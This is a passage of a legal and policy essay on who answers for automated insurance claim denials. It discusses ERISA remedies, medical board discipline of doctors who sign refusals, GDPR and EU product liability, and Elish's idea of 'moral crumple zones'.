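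When an insurer both decides claims and pays them, it profits by refusing them. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court treated this conflict of interest as one factor for judges to weigh. The conflict matters more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and less if it has taken steps to prevent bias, such as separating the people who decide claims from those who manage its finances. A patient could cite *Glenn* against an insurer that rewarded doctors for ending care on the forecast date.

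The patient could also argue that the court owes the insurer no deference. A plan gives discretion to a particular person or body, usually the named fiduciary, and some federal appeals courts have decided cases afresh because someone else made the decision. Others have done so when a plan missed its deadline and nobody decided. Federal rules for most health plans also support her argument, because if a plan breaks the appeal procedure in more than a trivial way, she can go to court and her appeal is treated as refused without any fiduciary having used its discretion.

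If a program produced the refusal and a doctor signed it unread, the patient can argue that nobody exercised the discretion the plan conferred. The majority in *Pintarich* used similar reasoning about an unread letter, and the taxpayer lost, but here the reasoning would help the patient. The argument is largely untested for software. Judge Drozd did not have to decide it because he thought Cigna's reading of its plans was unreasonable even if he deferred to the company.

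### Why winning may bring so little

Winning a closer review does not increase what the patient can recover. Ruby Calad, one of two patients in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), had a case much like the rehabilitation claim. After her operation, a Cigna discharge nurse decided she did not meet the criteria for a longer hospital stay. Calad went home, and complications sent her to an emergency room a few days later. She sued under a Texas law requiring health insurers to use ordinary care in their decisions.

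The Supreme Court held unanimously that ERISA displaced this claim. Calad could have paid for the extra hospital days herself and sued for the cost, or asked a court to order coverage before she left. Neither is realistic for a patient who has just had an operation and must decide within a day or two. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result under existing law but urged Congress and the Court to reconsider the limits on ERISA remedies.

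The same limits apply to the woman who fell in her kitchen. If she had stayed in the home another week at $500 a day, a court could award her $3,500 and perhaps her lawyer's fees. Because she left, there may be no benefit to award, and she generally can't claim damages for the second operation. ERISA also allows "appropriate equitable relief", which may include a payment for losses a fiduciary caused, but courts disagree about when patients can get it.

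A little arithmetic shows how this affects an insurer's incentives. Let B be the cost of the refused care and q the share of wrongly refused patients who eventually get it paid. If the insurer owes each of them only B, it saves an average of

(1 − q) × B

on every wrongful refusal, before legal costs. To remove that saving, the award would have to be at least B/q. If one wrongly refused patient in ten recovered the cost, each would need ten times the cost of the care.

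Awards of that size would also make insurers approve treatment of doubtful value and charge higher premiums for it. A company that runs a self-funded plan, by contrast, spends the employer's money, and employers can object to generous decisions. Six large employers sued UnitedHealth in 2026, alleging improper approvals and undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). A plan administrator therefore risks a lawsuit whether it wrongly approves or wrongly denies care, but the employer can claim large sums while the patient can usually claim only the price of her care.

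People whose insurance doesn't come from a private employer may have stronger remedies. In many states, a homeowner whose insurer unreasonably refuses a storm claim can sue for bad faith and recover more than the policy would have paid. *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, a Law360 article by policyholders' lawyers, predicts that an insurer's use of software designed to optimise payouts will strengthen bad-faith claims.

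### The Labor Department's case

A regulator can seek money for thousands of people who would never sue. The Labor Department did so in 2023, when it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth company that runs self-funded plans for employers, for allegedly refusing claims in bulk. The claims were for urine drug tests and emergency care. KFF notes that the alleged process did not necessarily involve AI.

UMR settled, and the settlement fund paid patients without requiring each of them to appeal, which neither a human sign-off nor an individual lawsuit could have done.

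Employers also have a duty under ERISA to monitor the companies they hire. An employer that never asked how its administrator refused claims could breach that duty. According to KFF, however, workers have not yet succeeded in suing employers for mismanaging their health plans in this way.

### When a signing doctor faces a licensing board

A patient can sue the insurer's doctor as well as the insurer, but she will probably gain little by it, because the insurer has more money and the plan owes any benefits. In a case over throat surgery, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Cross Motions for Judgment* decided in favour of both Cigna and its medical director, Melvin Watson, whom the patient had sued together.

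A complaint to a state medical board does not require proof of financial loss. The board can investigate the doctor's conduct, issue a reprimand, or restrict or withdraw the doctor's licence, but only if refusing payment falls within its authority. Doctors and insurers have disputed for decades whether it does.

In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an insurer's medical director had refused to approve a gallbladder operation on the grounds that it was medically unnecessary. An Arizona appeals court held that the board could review the refusal because it was a medical decision. Insurers argue that a medical director decides what a policy covers and doesn't treat anyone, so the patient can still have the treatment and pay for it. Many doctors reply that deciding whether a patient needs an operation takes medical judgement, and that few patients can pay for what an insurer refuses.

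The Arizona ruling does not bind other states. A reviewer may also hold a licence in one state and refuse care in another, so each state's board can treat the complaint as the other's responsibility. Arizona's legislators dropped a provision on unprofessional conduct that would have settled the matter there for cases where the reviewer had not read the file.

A board would have a stronger case against a doctor who falsely claimed to have reviewed a file than against one who read it and misjudged how soon the woman could go home. Reasonable doctors can disagree about a patient's recovery, but falsely claiming a review is dishonest whatever the patient needed. Iowa's signed statements of reasons may make such dishonesty easier to prove.

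### Why a controller cannot pass its duties on

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, places the main responsibility on the controller, which is the insurer if the woman is insured in Germany. The doctor it employs acts under its authority and is not normally a controller, so the insurer cannot answer a GDPR complaint by naming the doctor who signed.

In *GP v juris* (2024), a German lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database company after he had objected to it, and the company blamed an employee for not following its instructions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can't escape liability merely by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed instructions. An insurer that tells its doctors to read every file would therefore still answer for those who don't.

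Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage because an organisation broke the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice required claimants to prove a breach, actual damage and a causal link between them, but set no minimum seriousness for the damage. The Court has since held that compensation should cover the loss without punishing the organisation, and that the organisation must prove it was not at fault.

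Causation would be the difficult part of the rehabilitation claim. If the insurer broke Article 22 by letting software end payment on day 14, it could argue that a doctor who read the file would also have ended payment, so the automation made no difference. The woman would have to show that a doctor who reviewed her case properly would probably have noticed her infection and kept her in the home. A contract claim for the cost of the care avoids this problem, because she only has to show that she needed the care and that the policy covered it.

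A vendor that processes data on the insurer's instructions is liable only if it breaks the GDPR's specific rules for such vendors or departs from lawful instructions. If the insurer and the vendor are both responsible for the same damage, she can claim all of it from either, without having to work out which company caused the mistake. For example, if her damage was €6,000 and the vendor was one-third to blame, the insurer might have to pay her the full €6,000 and then recover €2,000 from the vendor. A vendor that is itself a controller, as SCHUFA was, has all the duties of a controller.

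A new EU directive on defective products may offer another route to compensation. It treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but the woman would still have to show that the forecasting program was defective and caused her fall. The vendor could reply that its forecast was a sound average for similar patients and that the insurer chose to stop paying.

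American patients have no comparable general right against a vendor, and no contract with it. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case also sued naviHealth, because UnitedHealth owns it, but the Humana plaintiffs sued only Humana. KFF reports that the Trump administration's proposals for federal AI legislation would protect developers further, by stopping states from penalising them for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. That protection is reasonable for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that an insurer misuses, but much less reasonable for a company that sells insurers forecasts to help them decide when to stop paying.

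### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and that this may protect the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

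An insurer's doctor could be in a similar position. The insurer chooses the software, puts the forecast beside the notes and sets how many files the doctor must clear each day. In both nH Predict lawsuits, the plaintiffs allege that employees who departed from the forecast risked losing their jobs. If that is true and a board could also discipline doctors for careless refusals, a doctor who followed the forecast to keep their job would risk their licence.

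The lawsuits so far do not fit Elish's pattern exactly, because the patients in all three class actions sued companies, not individual doctors. But UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna all argue in their defence that doctors made the decisions. A doctor's signature can therefore protect the company even if nobody blames the doctor. If the defence succeeds, the patient is left with the doctor, from whom she can recover almost nothing.

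Some evidence also supports holding individuals responsible. In an experiment published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000, students used a computer aid in a simulated flight task. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others. Making them answer for something else, such as their response time, did not have this effect.

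A doctor with a thousand refusals to sign in a day can't check the files the way a student in a simulator can check the instruments. Even doctors with enough time need to answer for the quality of their decisions. Cigna's monthly scorecard counts cases handled, which is closer to the kind of measure that did not help in the experiment.

### Keeping the institution liable whoever signs

German public law offers a model that keeps some personal responsibility without making individuals pay for ordinary mistakes. If an official wrongly harms someone while using public powers, Article 34 of the constitution generally makes the state or public body liable instead. The state or body can recover the money from the official only if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

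Legislators could apply the same rule to insurers. The insurer would compensate the patient whether a doctor, a nurse or a program made the mistake, and could not use employment contracts to pass the cost on to its doctors. A doctor who honestly misread a note would owe nothing, but one who signed hundreds of files without reading them might have to pay, unless the insurer had set a workload that made reading them impossible. Medical boards could still act against doctors who falsely claimed to have reviewed a file.

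A large insurer, however, may treat compensation as a business expense and change nothing. A doctor who fears losing their licence might refuse to sign even when the company would accept the risk. Regulators could hold a senior executive responsible for the review system, since that person can reduce workloads or withdraw a bad program and the signing doctor can't.

The amount of compensation would matter as much as who paid it. Under the limits in *Davila*, an insurer liable for every wrongful refusal might still owe the woman with the broken hip nothing for the week of care she never received or for the second operation.
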